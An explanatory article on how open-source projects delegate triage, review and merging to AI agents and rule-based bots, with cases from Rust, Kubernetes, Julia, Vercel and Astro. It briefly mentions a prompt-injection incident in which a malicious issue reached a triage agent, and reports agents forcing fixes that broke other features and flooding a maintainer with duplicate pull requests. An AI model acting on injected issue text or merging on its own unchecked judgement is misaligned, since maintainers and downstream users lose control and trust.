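# AI agents with maintainer powers in open-source projects: triage, review, approval and merging

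## What does a maintainer decide, and which decisions can be delegated?

Anyone may read, change and redistribute the source code of open-source software. Most open-source projects let strangers propose changes, but only a small group, the maintainers, can add them to the project's code. Maintainers also sort bug reports, judge the proposals and decide when to publish a new version, and many do this unpaid.

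Since 2025 some projects have handed parts of this work to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses at least some of the actions. Some agents only post comments, while others close bug reports or merge code. Since September 2026 GitHub, which hosts much open-source development, has let an agent's approval count towards accepting a change if an administrator allows it. Maintaining a project involves several different decisions, and a project can delegate some and keep others.

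### From issue to release

A project keeps its code, with the full history of changes, in a repository. It usually also has a public tracker where anyone can file an issue, which may be a bug report, a request or a question. To change the code, a person opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can discuss and review. If a maintainer accepts the change, merging adds it to the project's code.

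Two pull requests to the same library might each be ten lines long. One fixes formatting by re-indenting a file to match the project's style. The other renames an argument of a popular function, which changes the public interface, the set of functions that outside programs call.

Somebody first has to triage the issue, which means working out whether there is a real problem. This involves looking for duplicates, reproducing the bug, asking for missing details, applying labels, and closing issues that aren't worth pursuing. For the formatting fix, triage takes seconds, because a style checker can show whether the file breaks the rules. For the renamed argument, the issue may be that users find the old name confusing, and whether that is a defect is a matter of opinion. The Go project's *Oscar, an open-source contributor agent architecture* points out that resolving an issue does not always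 mean fixing it.

A maintainer also decides whether the project wants a change at all, which takes more knowledge of the project than checking indentation does. Nicholas Tindle, an engineer at the open-source agent project AutoGPT, says in GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* that his project almost never receives broken pull requests any more, and instead receives ones that work but don't fit the roadmap. The creator of Cobra, a library that Kubernetes' command-line tool depends on, argues in *The Maintainer's Dilemma* that this judgement rests on the codebase's past and its planned future, much of which nobody wrote down. He changes Cobra slowly because so many tools rely on it.

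Maintainers also decide, separately, whether the code is correct. Reviewers read it, and continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests each proposed change. Node.js' *collaborator-guide.md*, the handbook for maintainers of that JavaScript runtime, requires every fix to have a test that fails before the change and passes after it (as of version 20.19.2). CI can mostly establish whether the formatting fix is correct. It can pass the renamed argument even though the change breaks other programs, because the author will have updated the project's own tests to use the new name, and the programs that break are in other people's repositories. Node.js maintainers can therefore also run the test suites of a large selection of common outside packages.

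A correct and welcome change still needs permission to be merged. An approval is a reviewer's formal statement that a pull request may be merged. Node.js asks for approvals from two collaborators (its word for maintainers) who did not write the change, or from one if the pull request has been open for more than seven days. It also asks everyone to wait 48 hours before merging so that others can object. A change that breaks existing programs also needs approval from two voting members of the technical steering committee. The handbook's examples of changes that can skip the wait are documentation, tests and repairs of recent breakage, so the formatting fix does not automatically qualify.

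The release comes last, when most users receive the code. At the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, a release manager does the mechanical work and the project's management committee votes. The foundation's *release policy* requires at least three binding votes in favour and more votes for than against, and nobody can veto a release. Committee members must download the source and compile it on their own hardware before they vote yes. Nobody notices the formatting fix in a release, but the renamed argument may determine whether the release is a major version.

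### Permission and authority

An account's permissions on the platform are distinct from what the project has agreed the account may do, and the distinction matters more when an agent uses the account.

GitHub once had only three levels of access to a repository: read, write and admin. A project that wanted help with sorting issues had to give the helper full power to modify the code. GitHub's *Delegate responsibilities with expanded repository permissions* (2019) announced two more roles, triage and maintain. According to GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, the main powers now fall out like this:

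| Action | Lowest standard role that can do it |
|---|---|
| Comment, or submit a review that does not count towards a required approval | Read |
| Label, close, reopen, mark duplicates | Triage |
| Give an approval that counts where the project requires reviews | Write |
| Merge a pull request, or set it to merge automatically | Write |
| Create a release | Write |
| Change branch protection | Admin |

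Branch protection is a set of platform rules that block a merge until specified conditions are met. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, these can include a required number of approvals, passing CI, approval from a "code owner" responsible for the changed code, and a new approval if the author pushes changes after the last one. By default, the rules do not apply to administrators.

Under GitHub's standard roles, a person whose approval counts towards required reviews can also merge pull requests and publish releases, because the Write role includes all three powers. Organisations on GitHub's enterprise plan can define their own roles. A project that uses the standard roles but wants to delegate only some of these powers has to rely on agreement or branch protection to restrict the others.

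Projects often limit what people may do with the access they have. GitHub shows a green merge button to everyone with write access, but Node.js tells its collaborators never to use it, because they land changes with a separate tool that records who reviewed what. The Apache Software Foundation's *Committers' FAQs* define a committer as someone with write access to a project's code. *The ASF contributor ladder* gives the example of a committer who may commit documentation without review but must send code through review. Similarly, a release without the committee's vote is "just a set of files prepared by an individual", according to the foundation's *Release Creation Process*.

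A contributor is anyone who offers something to a project, but the names of the other roles vary. Node.js gives its triagers GitHub's Triage role, lets collaborators review and merge, and leaves final authority with the steering committee. Kubernetes' *Roles and responsibilities* divides its documentation team into members, whose reviews are optional advice; reviewers, whose comments the author must address; and approvers, who alone can have a change merged. An approver types a command, and a program merges the change once a reviewer has also signed off, so the authority to merge stays with people.

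Using an agent can make it unclear who is responsible for a change. The creator of Cobra used Google's coding agent Jules on two smaller projects, and Jules opened its pull requests under his name. The history therefore lists him as the author of code he didn't write, and any vulnerability in that code would be traced to him. Apache Magpie, a project that builds agent tools for maintainers, specifies in its *Principles of agentic interaction for open-source maintainers* (2026) that a maintainer is a human, not a bot or agent. Under that definition, an agent can hold permissions, but any authority behind its actions is delegated by a person.

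### Why hand anything over?

Code has become easy to produce, but reviewing it still takes a maintainer's time. While Cobra's creator was on a cruise, Jules opened more than 120 pull requests that repeated roughly five distinct changes. He had to confirm that each one was a duplicate before he could close it. In his view, evaluating and merging a change is far harder than writing one, and whoever accepts the code has to maintain it from then on.

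*The Maintainer's Dilemma* sets out five arrangements, from a human writing and a human reviewing to an AI writing, reviewing and merging. It then adds a sixth, already the case in many projects, in which nobody reviews. An agent's review should therefore be compared with the review a project would otherwise get. For the Go project, which has paid reviewers, that is careful human reading. Afero, another of the author's libraries, has 55 pull requests waiting, so the alternative there is no review.

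That is a good argument for letting an agent reply to people, but a weaker one for letting it merge. An unread pull request mostly harms its author, while a careless merge into a widely used library can harm everyone who depends on it. Ignoring reports can also harm users. While writing his essay, the same author discovered that a June 2025 report of a security hole in Afero was still open.

### Five levels of delegation

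Apache Magpie defines its own series of modes, from "Agentic Triage" up to "Agentic Autonomous", and projects opt into each one separately. Its modes are based on the kind of work, while the levels below are based on how close the agent comes to changing the code. A higher level does not always give the agent more discretion. For example, an agent that merges only when told to decides less by itself than one that closes issues without being asked.

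| What the agent does | Who decides | What people can undo | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | Whoever reads the comment | The comment, but not the time it took to read | Whoever acts on it |
| Labels and closes | The agent, case by case | Nearly everything | The maintainers who switched it on |
| Gives an approval that counts | The agent for one approval, people for the rest | The approval, until the merge | The administrator who let it count, and whoever merges |
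| Merges on a maintainer's command | The maintainer, for that one change | The merge, easily until release | That maintainer |
| Merges under a standing permission | Maintainers for the class of change, the agent for whether a case belongs to it | The merge, once somebody notices | The maintainers who set the rule |

The last column is an inference from how projects treat responsibility among people. GitHub records which account acted, but the person responsible may be someone else.

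The Go project's prototype agent, Gaby, only comments. The project also planned labelling and routing but had not built them. When someone files an issue, Gaby replies with at most ten links to related material, or posts nothing if it finds no close match. One reporter had searched at length for an existing issue and missed it, and Gaby linked to the exact duplicate. On the formatting fix, a commenting agent can list the lines that break the style rules. On the renamed argument, it can find the old thread in which maintainers rejected the same idea, which is probably more useful. Advisory review is also a form of comment, because the agent may give a verdict on the code but the verdict does not count towards the conditions for a merge. Comments still take up attention. AutoGPT had an agent explain every CI failure, then turned the comments off because its CI fails a lot and the explanations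 had become noise.

Labelling and closing look almost as safe, and for the formatting fix they are, because someone can reopen it if the agent closes it wrongly. Closing the interface change is riskier because it amounts to ruling that the project doesn't want the change, and a contributor who has left may not come back when the proposal is reopened. Labels can also have consequences. In Node.js, one label starts a CI run and another, "semver-major", marks a change that could break existing programs and so needs the steering committee. If an agent leaves that label off the renamed argument, the change may miss the project's strictest review. Apache Magpie treats every label as a change of state that a maintainer must confirm, and describes mass triage without such checks as "delegating their committer authority to a program".

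If a project requires two approvals and counts an agent's as one of them, a single human reviewer is enough. If it requires only one, branch protection no longer guarantees that any human has read the change. GitHub also lets a project merge a pull request automatically once all conditions are met, in which case the final approval is in effect the merge. This matters little for the formatting fix, because CI has already checked nearly everything, but it matters more for the interface change. In Node.js, a collaborator who approves a change accepts responsibility for it. An agent's approval can meet GitHub's requirement, but the agent can't be held responsible, so the responsibility falls back on the people around it.

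An agent that merges on command does what the Kubernetes program does, perhaps with more preparation, since it can check CI and tidy the commit message before waiting for approval. The safeguard is per-action confirmation, in which a human approves each change of state. Apache Magpie also accepts a one-key "all" for a batch, provided that the agent has shown every item first. This arrangement works well for the change that renames an argument, because the maintainers have already debated the design and only the mechanics remain. Formatting fixes are riskier, because people stop reading after dozens of trivial confirmations. Under Apache Magpie's governing principles, a prompt is a control "only while the human still reads it".

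A Node.js collaborator can revert a mistaken merge on the main branch with an ordinary pull request. Reverting is harder once the change has reached the release lines that users install. If the change renamed an argument, for example, some programs will have adopted the new name by then, and a revert would break them. The steering committee discusses what to do in these cases, and it has often reverted the change in the release lines while keeping it on the main branch.

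Under a standing permission, maintainers set a rule in advance for a class of cases, and the agent acts on anything that falls within it without a person reviewing the individual change first. Apache Magpie forbids standing approvals, with a narrow exception for classes such as formatting, licence headers and broken links. The exception is off by default and excludes security changes. Before using it, a project must have run the lesser modes with human confirmation for two release cycles and have evidence that its contributors are better off, not just that work is moving faster.

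The formatting fix is the natural one to delegate. According to Apache Magpie's founding proposal, agents should handle mechanical review so that people can discuss design. Someone or something must still check that the change affects only formatting, because indentation determines what a Python program does, and a "formatting" change can alter its behaviour. A project can check this without a language model by running its own formatter on the old file and confirming that the result matches the proposal exactly. No comparable check exists for the renamed argument, because a test can't determine whether a clearer name is worth breaking other people's programs.

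## What could bots merge before language models?

Rule-based bots, which act on fixed conditions and use no language model, have merged code for open-source projects since at least 2013. Some merge a change after a named person has approved it. Others merge routine updates or admit packages to a public registry, often without anyone looking at the individual case.

### Merging what a person has approved

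Graydon Hoare wrote the merge bot bors while he was technical lead of the programming language Rust, because he thought most projects tested their code in the wrong order. His *Not Rocket Science Rule* (2014) explains that some projects accepted code first and tested it afterwards, while others tested each pull request in isolation and then merged it, with no guarantee that the combination worked. Suppose one pull request renames a function's argument and another adds a call that uses the old name. Each passes its own tests, but the code breaks once both are merged. Hoare's solution was to "automatically maintain a repository of code that always passes all the tests".

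According to the documentation for graydon's *bors*, the original bot worked like this:

1. It looked for the comment "r+" from a reviewer named in its configuration file, which listed five people for Rust. If no reviewer had commented, it did nothing.
2. It combined the approved change with the latest main branch on a separate test branch.
3. It waited for the test results on the combined code, which for Rust came from Linux, Windows, BSD and Mac machines.
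4. If the tests passed, it moved the main branch forward to exactly the code that had passed. If someone had changed the main branch in the meantime, it stopped with an error.

Its successor, Homu, kept this order but received notifications from GitHub instead of reloading everything on each run, as bors had. In January 2026, Ieni announced in *Infrastructure Team 2025 Q4 Recap and Q1 2026 Plan* that a new program, also called bors, had replaced Homu for the Rust compiler.

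People still decide which changes Bors merges. The Rust Project's *Review policies* require at least one person who knows the relevant code to review each compiler change. Bors can't enforce this because it checks whether an account has permission to approve changes but has no record of who understands which part of the compiler. The policy therefore asks reviewers not to give the final "r+" on code they don't know well. A reviewer can type "r=" followed by a colleague's name to record that colleague's approval, but the policy allows this only if the colleague did the review. Reviewers can also give a pull request's author permission to approve that pull request only.

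Bors enforces conditions that people have expressed as labels or numbers. The Rust Project's settings block approval of a change while a label shows that it is waiting for a formal decision by one of the language's teams. They also count a CI run as a failure if it finishes in under ten minutes. A full run takes about three and a half hours, according to the Rust Project's *Rollup Procedure*, so a run that passes in under ten minutes probably skipped most of the tests.

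Each test takes three and a half hours, so a queue that tested one change at a time would get through about seven a day. Rust therefore tests many small approved changes together in a "rollup", and people choose what goes into it by judging what might break. Reviewers mark each change by risk, from documentation edits, which are nearly always safe to include, to changes that might slow the compiler, which bors keeps out of rollups. The procedure's suggested starting batch for a newcomer is five safe changes, four ordinary ones and one risky one. If the batch fails, someone reads the logs, removes the change that caused the failure and builds the batch again.

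Kubernetes spreads the decision over more people. Directories in its repositories can contain a file that names the reviewers and approvers for the code there. According to Kubernetes' *OWNERS Files*, when someone opens a pull request, the project's automation system, Prow, suggests at least two reviewers and an approver from each relevant file. A satisfied reviewer comments "/lgtm" ("looks good to me"), and Prow adds a label. Approvers then consider wider questions, such as compatibility with older versions, and comment "/approve". Prow adds a second label once an approver from each relevant file has done so.

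Tide, the part of Prow that merges, then takes over. Its merge criteria amount to a GitHub search for open pull requests that have both labels and none of the blocking ones, such as "do-not-merge/hold", as Kubernetes' *Configuring Tide* explains. Before merging, Tide makes sure the required tests pass against the latest main branch, rerunning them if necessary. It also posts a status on each pull request showing which requirement is missing. An open issue with the right label halts merging for a branch or the whole repository. Kubernetes' *Maintainer's Guide to Tide* advises against letting people or other bots merge alongside Tide, because every merge invalidates the tests already running for other changes.

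The labels can overstate how much review took place. If an approver types "/lgtm", Prow treats it as "/approve" too, so one person can supply both labels. Any member of the Kubernetes organisation can give an "/lgtm", even if they don't know the code. Kubernetes discourages both practices because at least two people are meant to review each change, but Tide will still merge the result. It checks only that authorised accounts typed the required commands. Whether a person controls each account, and how carefully they read the code, depends on which accounts the project authorises.

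### Updating dependencies

Most software relies on packages written by other people, called dependencies, and new versions of these come out frequently. GitHub's Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, open a pull request when a new version appears. The pull request often changes little more than a version number. By convention, a "patch" release fixes bugs, a "minor" release adds features without breaking anything, and a "major" release may break programs that use the package.

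A maintainer can write a rule based on those categories. When Dependabot opens a pull request, a workflow reads GitHub's data about the update, including the dependency's name and whether the update is major, minor or patch. If the update matches the rule, the workflow turns on automatic merging, and GitHub merges the pull request once it meets the branch protection rules. GitHub's example covers only patch updates to one named dependency, while an example from Renovate covers all minor and patch updates. The application platform Nais publishes a workflow that merges those too, along with major updates to the components of its GitHub workflows. *Automerge configuration and troubleshooting*, an early Renovate guide by HonkingGoose and Arkins, recommends automatic merging for updates that a maintainer would have merged without further thought.

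A rule that merges patch releases automatically relies on the dependency's author to label releases correctly and on the project's tests to catch mistakes. Suppose a library's author renames a function's argument and mistakenly publishes the change as a patch. Every project with this rule will merge it unless the project's tests call that function.

Some projects require an approval before any merge, and a bot can supply that too. An older version of GitHub's guide includes a workflow that submits an approving review on Dependabot's pull requests. At the University of Cambridge, which uses GitHub's competitor GitLab, someone other than the author must approve each change, and a second bot does so for automatic merges. These approvals show that a pull request came from the expected bot or fell into the expected class, but nobody has assessed the code. Cambridge has enabled a "moderate" level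 of automatic merging by default since August 2026. Its approving bot works only during working hours from Monday to Friday, which makes it more likely that someone is there to revert a bad update, according to the university's *How to enable automerge with renovatebot*.

*Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022), a study of Dependabot that predates the current agents, asked developers what they wanted from the tool. Nineteen respondents asked for automatic merging under set conditions. Some developers thought a good test suite left hardly anything to review, so updates might as well merge when the tests passed. Another 29 answers concerned grouping several updates into one pull request. Some of these developers wanted the bot to identify "safe" updates and combine them, leaving the others for careful review. This is much harder to do, because a version number shows only how the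 package's author classified the update, and its safety depends on how each project uses the package. These answers are evidence of demand for automatic merging, but they don't measure how often such merges broke something, so they can't settle whether the developers were right to trust their tests.

### Admitting packages to Julia's registry

Julia is a programming language used mostly for scientific computing. Its General registry is the public list that its package manager uses to install packages by name. To add a package or a new version, an author asks a bot called Registrator to open a pull request against the registry. Merging that pull request publishes the entry, but the package's code stays in the author's repository.

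People used to do all the merging. When a user asked on the Julia forum how long it took, in *How does the General registry work?*, a maintainer replied that it was "basically determined by mine and Stefans morning coffee". The registry then introduced AutoMerge, a bot that applies a written admission policy. According to the *Announcement* of the first version, the conditions for a new package included:

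- a name that starts with a capital letter, ends in lower case or a single digit and has at least five letters;
- a first version number of 0.0.1, 0.1.0 or 1.0.0;
- a repository address that ends in the package's name;
- a statement of which versions of each dependency the package works with.

A package that fails the automatic checks can still be merged, but a person has to approve it. JuliaRegistries' *Automatic merging guidelines* describe the rules as deliberately conservative and warn that perfectly good names may fail. Package authors can run the name check before submitting to find out about any problem.

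According to a copy of the Julia registry's own description, AutoMerge also waits three days before merging a new package, so that the community can comment, and 15 minutes before merging a new version of an existing one. Three days is long enough for someone to notice a misleading name, but hardly anyone will look at a new version within 15 minutes, so in practice those merges happen without human review.

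According to an older version of the documentation for RegistryCI, the software behind AutoMerge, any comment on a pull request turns off automatic merging for it unless the comment contains the text "[noblock]". Someone who objects to a merge can therefore stop it without special permission and without first persuading anyone. But a pointless comment can also delay a good package until a maintainer attends to it.

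The registry has since changed how people overrule the bot. One check rejects names that are too close to existing ones, and it blocked many legitimate packages. A maintainer would add a label approving the name, then had to return after three days to merge by hand. Maintainers often forgot, so many of these pull requests sat for some time. According to *Improvements to the package registration workflow in the General registry*, AutoMerge now skips that check when the label is present and merges after the usual wait if everything else passes. A person still judges whether two names are confusingly similar, and anyone with triage access can apply the label.

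### Rules and judgement

In all these arrangements, the bot tests conditions that someone could write down before the change existed, such as whether a pull request has the label or a name has five letters. Two people who check will get the same answer, and the author can usually predict it. No such condition settles whether to merge the renamed argument, so an agent that merges it because the new name seems better is making a judgement, even if GitHub records the merge the same way as one by Tide.

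The older bots depend on human judgement. In Rust and Kubernetes, a reviewer judges each change. For dependency updates and Julia packages, maintainers judge a whole class of changes when they write the merge rule, and accept that some bad ones will get through.

An agent built on a language model may merge a formatting fix only when it passes the formatter check, or it may read the change and judge for itself that only formatting is affected. The merge depends on the model's judgment only in the second case. This difference matters for any standing permission based on classes of change, such as Apache Magpie's narrow exception.

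The precedents are good evidence that projects can let a program write to their main branch if they limit what it may merge. They also suggest how to set the limits. GitHub's example names a single dependency, and Julia publishes its conditions, so an author whose package fails can find out why. Mistakes also need to be easy to undo. Rust's policy is to quickly revert changes that cause serious regressions, to revert when the severity is in doubt, and to let reviewers approve their own reverts. Projects could apply the same practices to an agent.

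Rust's long experience with merge bots is much weaker evidence about whether software can judge a change. If the compiler's main branch is in good shape, that is because of its reviewers and tests, which bors made sure nobody skipped. Errors in a rule are also easier to correct than errors in an agent's judgment. Julia's name check was too strict in a consistent way, so one change to AutoMerge resolved the whole class of complaints. An agent that misjudges one interface change may handle the next one correctly, so maintainers can't be sure what to fix.

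Julia's registry has already reached the limits of what its rules can check. A thread from around January 2025 on Julia Discourse, the language's forum, is about a new AutoMerge requirement that breaking releases come with release notes. A bot can check that the notes exist, but not whether they would help a user whose program has stopped working. In another thread, last active in October 2025, someone asks about a rule against registering "vibe-coded" packages, which people generate with a language model and barely read. Such a package can still have a five-letter name, a standard version number and a complete list of dependencies, so someone has to read the code to find out whether it is any good.

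## How do agents triage issues, and what happens to the backlog?

A rule-based bot can check that a bug report fills in every field of a template, but somebody still has to find out whether the bug exists. *IssueLighter* (2026), a paper on spotting invalid reports, cites research on deep-learning compilers in which 41.7% of reports were false alarms and took developers about as long to handle as real bugs. It also cites a study of 279 GitHub projects whose developers took five months on average to close an issue marked "wontfix". Maintainers told GitHub that triage, finding similar issues and writing minimal reproductions were among their main concerns.

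Agents still do little triage in most projects. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) traced the use of AI through 120,918 bug reports filed in 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. The share of maintainers' replies that involved AI rose from 0.07% in 2024 to 3.40% in 2026. Projects that have automated most of their triage are therefore unusual, and most of what outsiders know about their results comes from the people who built the systems.

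### From a new report to a closed issue

A full triage pipeline does roughly the following, though few projects run every step:

1. Classify the report as a bug, a feature request or a question, and label it.
2. Search for duplicates and related discussions.
3. Reproduce the bug in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage if the reporter's code is malicious.
4. Diagnose the cause, and check whether the behaviour is a defect or intended.
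5. Write a fix and test it.
6. Ask the reporter to try the fix.
7. Close the issue, or hand it to a person along with the evidence.

An agent needs very few powers to classify items. GitHub's AI Moderator, described in GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026), can label an item, hide a comment, ask for human follow-up or do nothing. In one logged run, it looked up who belonged to the team, read a pull request's history and searched for related issues, then added labels, hid at least one comment and flagged the case for follow-up. Anyone can retrace these steps in the log, but the post omits what the hidden comment contained, so readers can't judge whether the agent was right to hide it.

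*What Drives Issue Resolution Speed?* (2025), a study of scientific workflow software, found that labelling and assigning an issue had the strongest association with closing it, although the effects were small. This doesn't show that labels make anyone work faster, since maintainers may label the issues they already intend to deal with.

To find duplicates, an agent has to recognise when two people have described the same problem in different words. The Go project's Oscar does this with embeddings. A language model turns each issue, document or discussion into a vector, for example a list of 768 numbers, scaled to length one. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For two such vectors **a** and **b**, the sum a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₇₆₈b₇₆₈ equals the cosine of the angle between them, so a value near 1 suggests the texts are about the same thing. Oscar's prototype,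 Gaby, searches a database of these vectors for the closest matches and posts links on new issues.

Gaby usually replies within a minute or two, while the reporter is still around to add details. Its links to related issues can also help maintainers. When a maintainer reported that Go's test-coverage tool was producing wrong line positions, Gaby linked to an older issue about the same positions, and the fix for that issue had caused the new bug. In another case, a reporter agreed that Gaby had found a near duplicate but asked the project to leave the new issue open for a while to see how many users cared. An agent with permission to close duplicates might have closed it at once.

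Reproducing a bug is often the slow part. A maintainer can spend hours on it before starting on a fix, Phillips writes in *How we built a software factory to drive Astro’s GitHub issue count*, which describes the triage system at Astro, a framework for building websites. Agents struggle with it as well. In *From Bug Reports to Browser-Executable Procedures* (2026), a language model wrote a script directly from each report of a bug in a web interface. The scripts reproduced between 1.34% and 4.82% of the bugs, depending on the dataset, and often failed because they didn't set up the conditions the bug needed. In *AgentBug-Smith* (2026), the better of two existing tools reproduced at most 13.78% of 225 reported bugs in the software that surrounds AI agents.

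Both papers introduce a tool that performs better than the existing ones, which gives researchers little incentive to get the best results from the alternatives. Even so, the failure rates are high enough that "could not reproduce" is a poor reason for an agent to close an issue.

A script that appears to reproduce a bug can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found that maintainers rejected 23.53% of the AI-generated reproducers (code or steps meant to trigger the bug) submitted with bug reports, against 5.14% of the others. Yet the odds of a report being valid were 2.25 times as high when AI had helped with reproduction. These findings are compatible because trying to trigger a bug can weed out imaginary ones, even if the resulting script is often wrong. Both findings concern material that reporters supplied, and a project's own agent may do better because the maintainers control its environment.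 Someone should still check that the script fails for the reason given in the report.

The diagnosis also affects how well the next agent can write a fix. *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025) compared issues where maintainers merged the pull request from GitHub's coding agent with issues where they closed it unmerged. The successful issues were shorter and well scoped, pointed to the relevant parts of the project and explained how to make the change. Most users can't write an issue like that because they don't know the code, so the diagnosis has to add the missing details.

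### One feature request at Vercel

Vercel, which hosts web applications, maintains the AI SDK, an open-source library for building software on top of language models. The library has over 20 million downloads a week. By late June 2026 it had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) describes the pipeline of agents that the company built in response.

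The team started with classification and added agents for reproducing bugs, fixing them, reviewing pull requests, updating documentation, and analysing and implementing features. Another agent makes backports, which are copies of a change adapted for older versions that the project still supports. The team chose separate agents over one agent with a set of skills because it expected them to be easier to test and debug. Each agent runs in its own sandbox with only the passwords and keys its task requires.

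On 24 July, in issue 17898, a user asked for a way to block particular domains when an application searches the web through OpenAI. The first agent labelled it a feature request, with high confidence, and posted its reasons.

A second agent checked whether the feature was missing. It wrote a probe, a small program that looked for the option in the current code, and the probe failed because the option wasn't there. The agent then wrote a specification for adding an optional `blockedDomains` setting to the existing search tool and passing its value to OpenAI's `blocked_domains` field. It also checked that the addition suited the library's architecture and wouldn't break existing programs, and listed the documentation to update.

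A third agent wrote the code and opened a pull request. It ran a real OpenAI search with wikipedia.org blocked, confirmed that the search couldn't reach the site, and attached the test as evidence. A review agent then rated the feature fully implemented, with a low risk of side effects or of breaking existing programs and no risk to performance, and approved the change. Lars Grammel, one of the post's authors, read the evidence and the code, then merged the pull request.

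The backport agent then opened pull requests for versions 5 and 6. The change conflicted with the version 5 code, so the agent committed the conflicted state with a label marking the conflict. Seventeen minutes later, it pushed a tested solution. Grammel reviewed and merged both pull requests.

This request was easy to accept because OpenAI already offered the feature, the setting was optional, and programs that didn't use it would work as before. The probe established a fact that a maintainer would otherwise have had to check, but it couldn't show that the project should add the feature. For the renamed argument, a similar probe would confirm only that the argument still had its old name.

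The review scores also depend on the specification. If the analysis agent had misunderstood what the user wanted, the implementation agent could have built the wrong feature exactly as specified, and a reviewer that compared the code with the specification would have found nothing wrong. Grammel's reading is the only check in the chain not done by an agent. Vercel requires human approval for every merge and expects reviewers to match the time they spend to the risk of the change, from a glance at a documentation fix to a thorough review of a new public interface.

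Grammel and Dodds divide the factory's runs into four outcomes. A "success" can ship. In a "flawed" run, an agent produced the wrong thing, so the team improves its instructions or adds a test case. A "blocked" run lacked something, such as a credential or a service, which the team then provides. A "manual" run reached a limit set on purpose, and the team asks whether the factory has improved enough for the team to remove it. The post doesn't say how many runs ended in each outcome. Grammel says in a video quoted in *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) that the team learns to trust a particular agent set-up after it has succeeded on a category of bugs. The success rate for each category would let outsiders judge whether that trust is justified.

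The post does give several results after just over four weeks of use:

| Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Open issues | From 1,022 in late June to 844 in early August |
| Open bugs | Down by roughly 25% |
| Issues closed in July | The factory closed over 75% of them |
| Pull requests merged to the main branch each week | The factory wrote 25% to 35% of them |
| Pull requests merged to version 6 each week | The factory wrote over 50% of them |

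The number of open issues fell by 178, about 17%, even though the project was receiving over 100 new issues a month. People and agents together must therefore have closed more than 300 over about six weeks.

The post's results section shows that the factory accounted for 70-80% of closed issues, a figure that excludes the 844 issues that remained open. The introduction omits this qualification when it claims that the factory "closes 70-80% of issues", and MacManus repeats the claim. The post also doesn't report how many closures followed a fix.

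The backports are better evidence that agents have added something. Vercel used to skip many of them because resolving the conflicts wasn't worth a person's time. Users of older versions now get fixes they would have missed. But these are all Vercel's own figures, and the company sells the hosting, queues and sandboxes that the factory runs on and ends its post with a button for deploying a similar system.

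### Astro asks the reporter

Astro's system handles bug reports with four agents. The first tries to reproduce the bug by running the example project the reporter provided. The second adds logging to the code to find the cause. The third reads the tests, comments and documentation to decide whether the behaviour is a bug or intended. The fourth writes tests that fail because of the bug, then writes a fix. Each agent works separately and leaves its findings in a file for the next.

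Vercel separated its agents mainly to make them easier to maintain. Astro did so because, according to Phillips, language models tend to force a solution even when there may be no bug. An agent that has spent an hour reproducing and diagnosing a reported bug is probably in a poor position to conclude that the software works as designed. But a fresh agent still reads what the earlier ones wrote, so it can repeat their mistakes.

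If the agents find a fix, the system publishes a preview release and posts the findings, the full logs and installation instructions on the issue. The reporter can install the preview in the project where the bug appeared. If the reporter confirms that the fix works, the system relabels the issue "fix verified" and opens a pull request. Fred Schott, Astro's creator, told MacManus that users now verify fixes "before we even look at it".

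The reporter's test is a better check than a second agent's opinion, because the reporter has the configuration that caused the trouble. It also saves maintainers from reviewing a fix that doesn't help. But a reporter can test only one project, so a fix that works there may still break others. In several related Astro bugs, the agent kept trying to change the same condition in the code that updates a page while a developer is editing it. The change fixed the reported bug but broke other features, and no test covered that condition. A reporter who didn't use those features would have confirmed the fix.

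Astro's maintainers added a comment explaining why the condition was there, and the agent stopped trying to change it. Phillips treats failures like this as signs that the code has unclear boundaries, missing explanations or too few tests. This habit is useful because such comments also help the next human contributor. But as a general explanation it attributes too many failures to the code, because it leaves out cases where the code was clear and the model was wrong.

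Astro's open issues fell from over 200 to about 30, and Phillips expected them to reach zero within a month, for the first time in the repository's history. He says the team didn't get there by ignoring reports or automatically closing old ones. Astro has cut a much larger share of its backlog than Vercel, though the two trackers differ in size and in what people ask for. Phillips published his account on the blog of Cloudflare, whose model-hosting service appears in the sample configuration. He doesn't break down the closures by reason or explain what happens when a reporter never replies.

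The Go project had different goals for the older Oscar project. It wanted to reduce the effort that maintainers spend on issues, proposed changes and forum questions, and to help more people become productive maintainers. It explicitly ruled out automating coding, reasoning that "writing code is the fun part of writing software". The design also gives the language model a smaller role. A maintainer would describe a task in ordinary language, the model would translate it into a call to a conventional, predictable tool, and the maintainer could check that call before it ran.

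The Go project decided against letting a model edit issues and code directly because, according to its description, this demands more than language models can do. Vercel and Astro now do much of what it ruled out, so that judgement is out of date. The project's preference for predictable tools holds up better, because a maintainer can check one tool call more easily than a series of free-form edits. The project also proposed asking reporters for missing examples, running code to find out which Go versions have a bug, and searching the history for the change that introduced it, but the description lists all of this as not yet built. The repository's five most recent changes are automatic dependency updates, which suggests work on the prototype has slowed or stopped.

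### Reviving dormant repositories

Vercel and Astro had active teams with too many reports. Many other open-source projects have old reports that nobody is working on. Don Syme, who designed the programming language F# and works at GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, maintains about seven repositories. He built an agent called Repo Assist for projects in this state. It can label issues, answer questions, propose fixes and make engineering improvements (Syme, 2026, *Repo Assist*).

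Tessl's *AI Native DevCon 2026 London* (2026) reproduces a talk in which Syme described how the agent works. About once a day, it reads its notes from earlier runs and picks a couple of tasks from a list that the maintainer can edit. It can read the repository but can't change it directly. A separate stage checks the output for threats and carries out only the kinds of action the workflow allows, such as creating one issue or one pull request, but never merging.

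By default, GitHub's workflows also ignore issues from untrusted contributors, according to Tessl's *Every Repo Is a Software Factory Now* (2026), a write-up of an interview with Syme. A project that wants an agent to triage those issues has to turn this protection off, which exposes the agent to malicious issues like the one in the Cline triage incident.

Syme's first example is FSharp.Data, a library with a large backlog that nobody was likely to read. After he turned on the Repo Assist agent in March 2026, it commented on issues from as far back as 2018, and he worked through the whole backlog and made three major releases. In *The Impact of Automated Repository Maintenance Assistance*, Syme reports that 13 repositories using the agent closed 578 issues in total. The median repository closed issues eight times as fast as before, and pull requests were merged ten times as fast.

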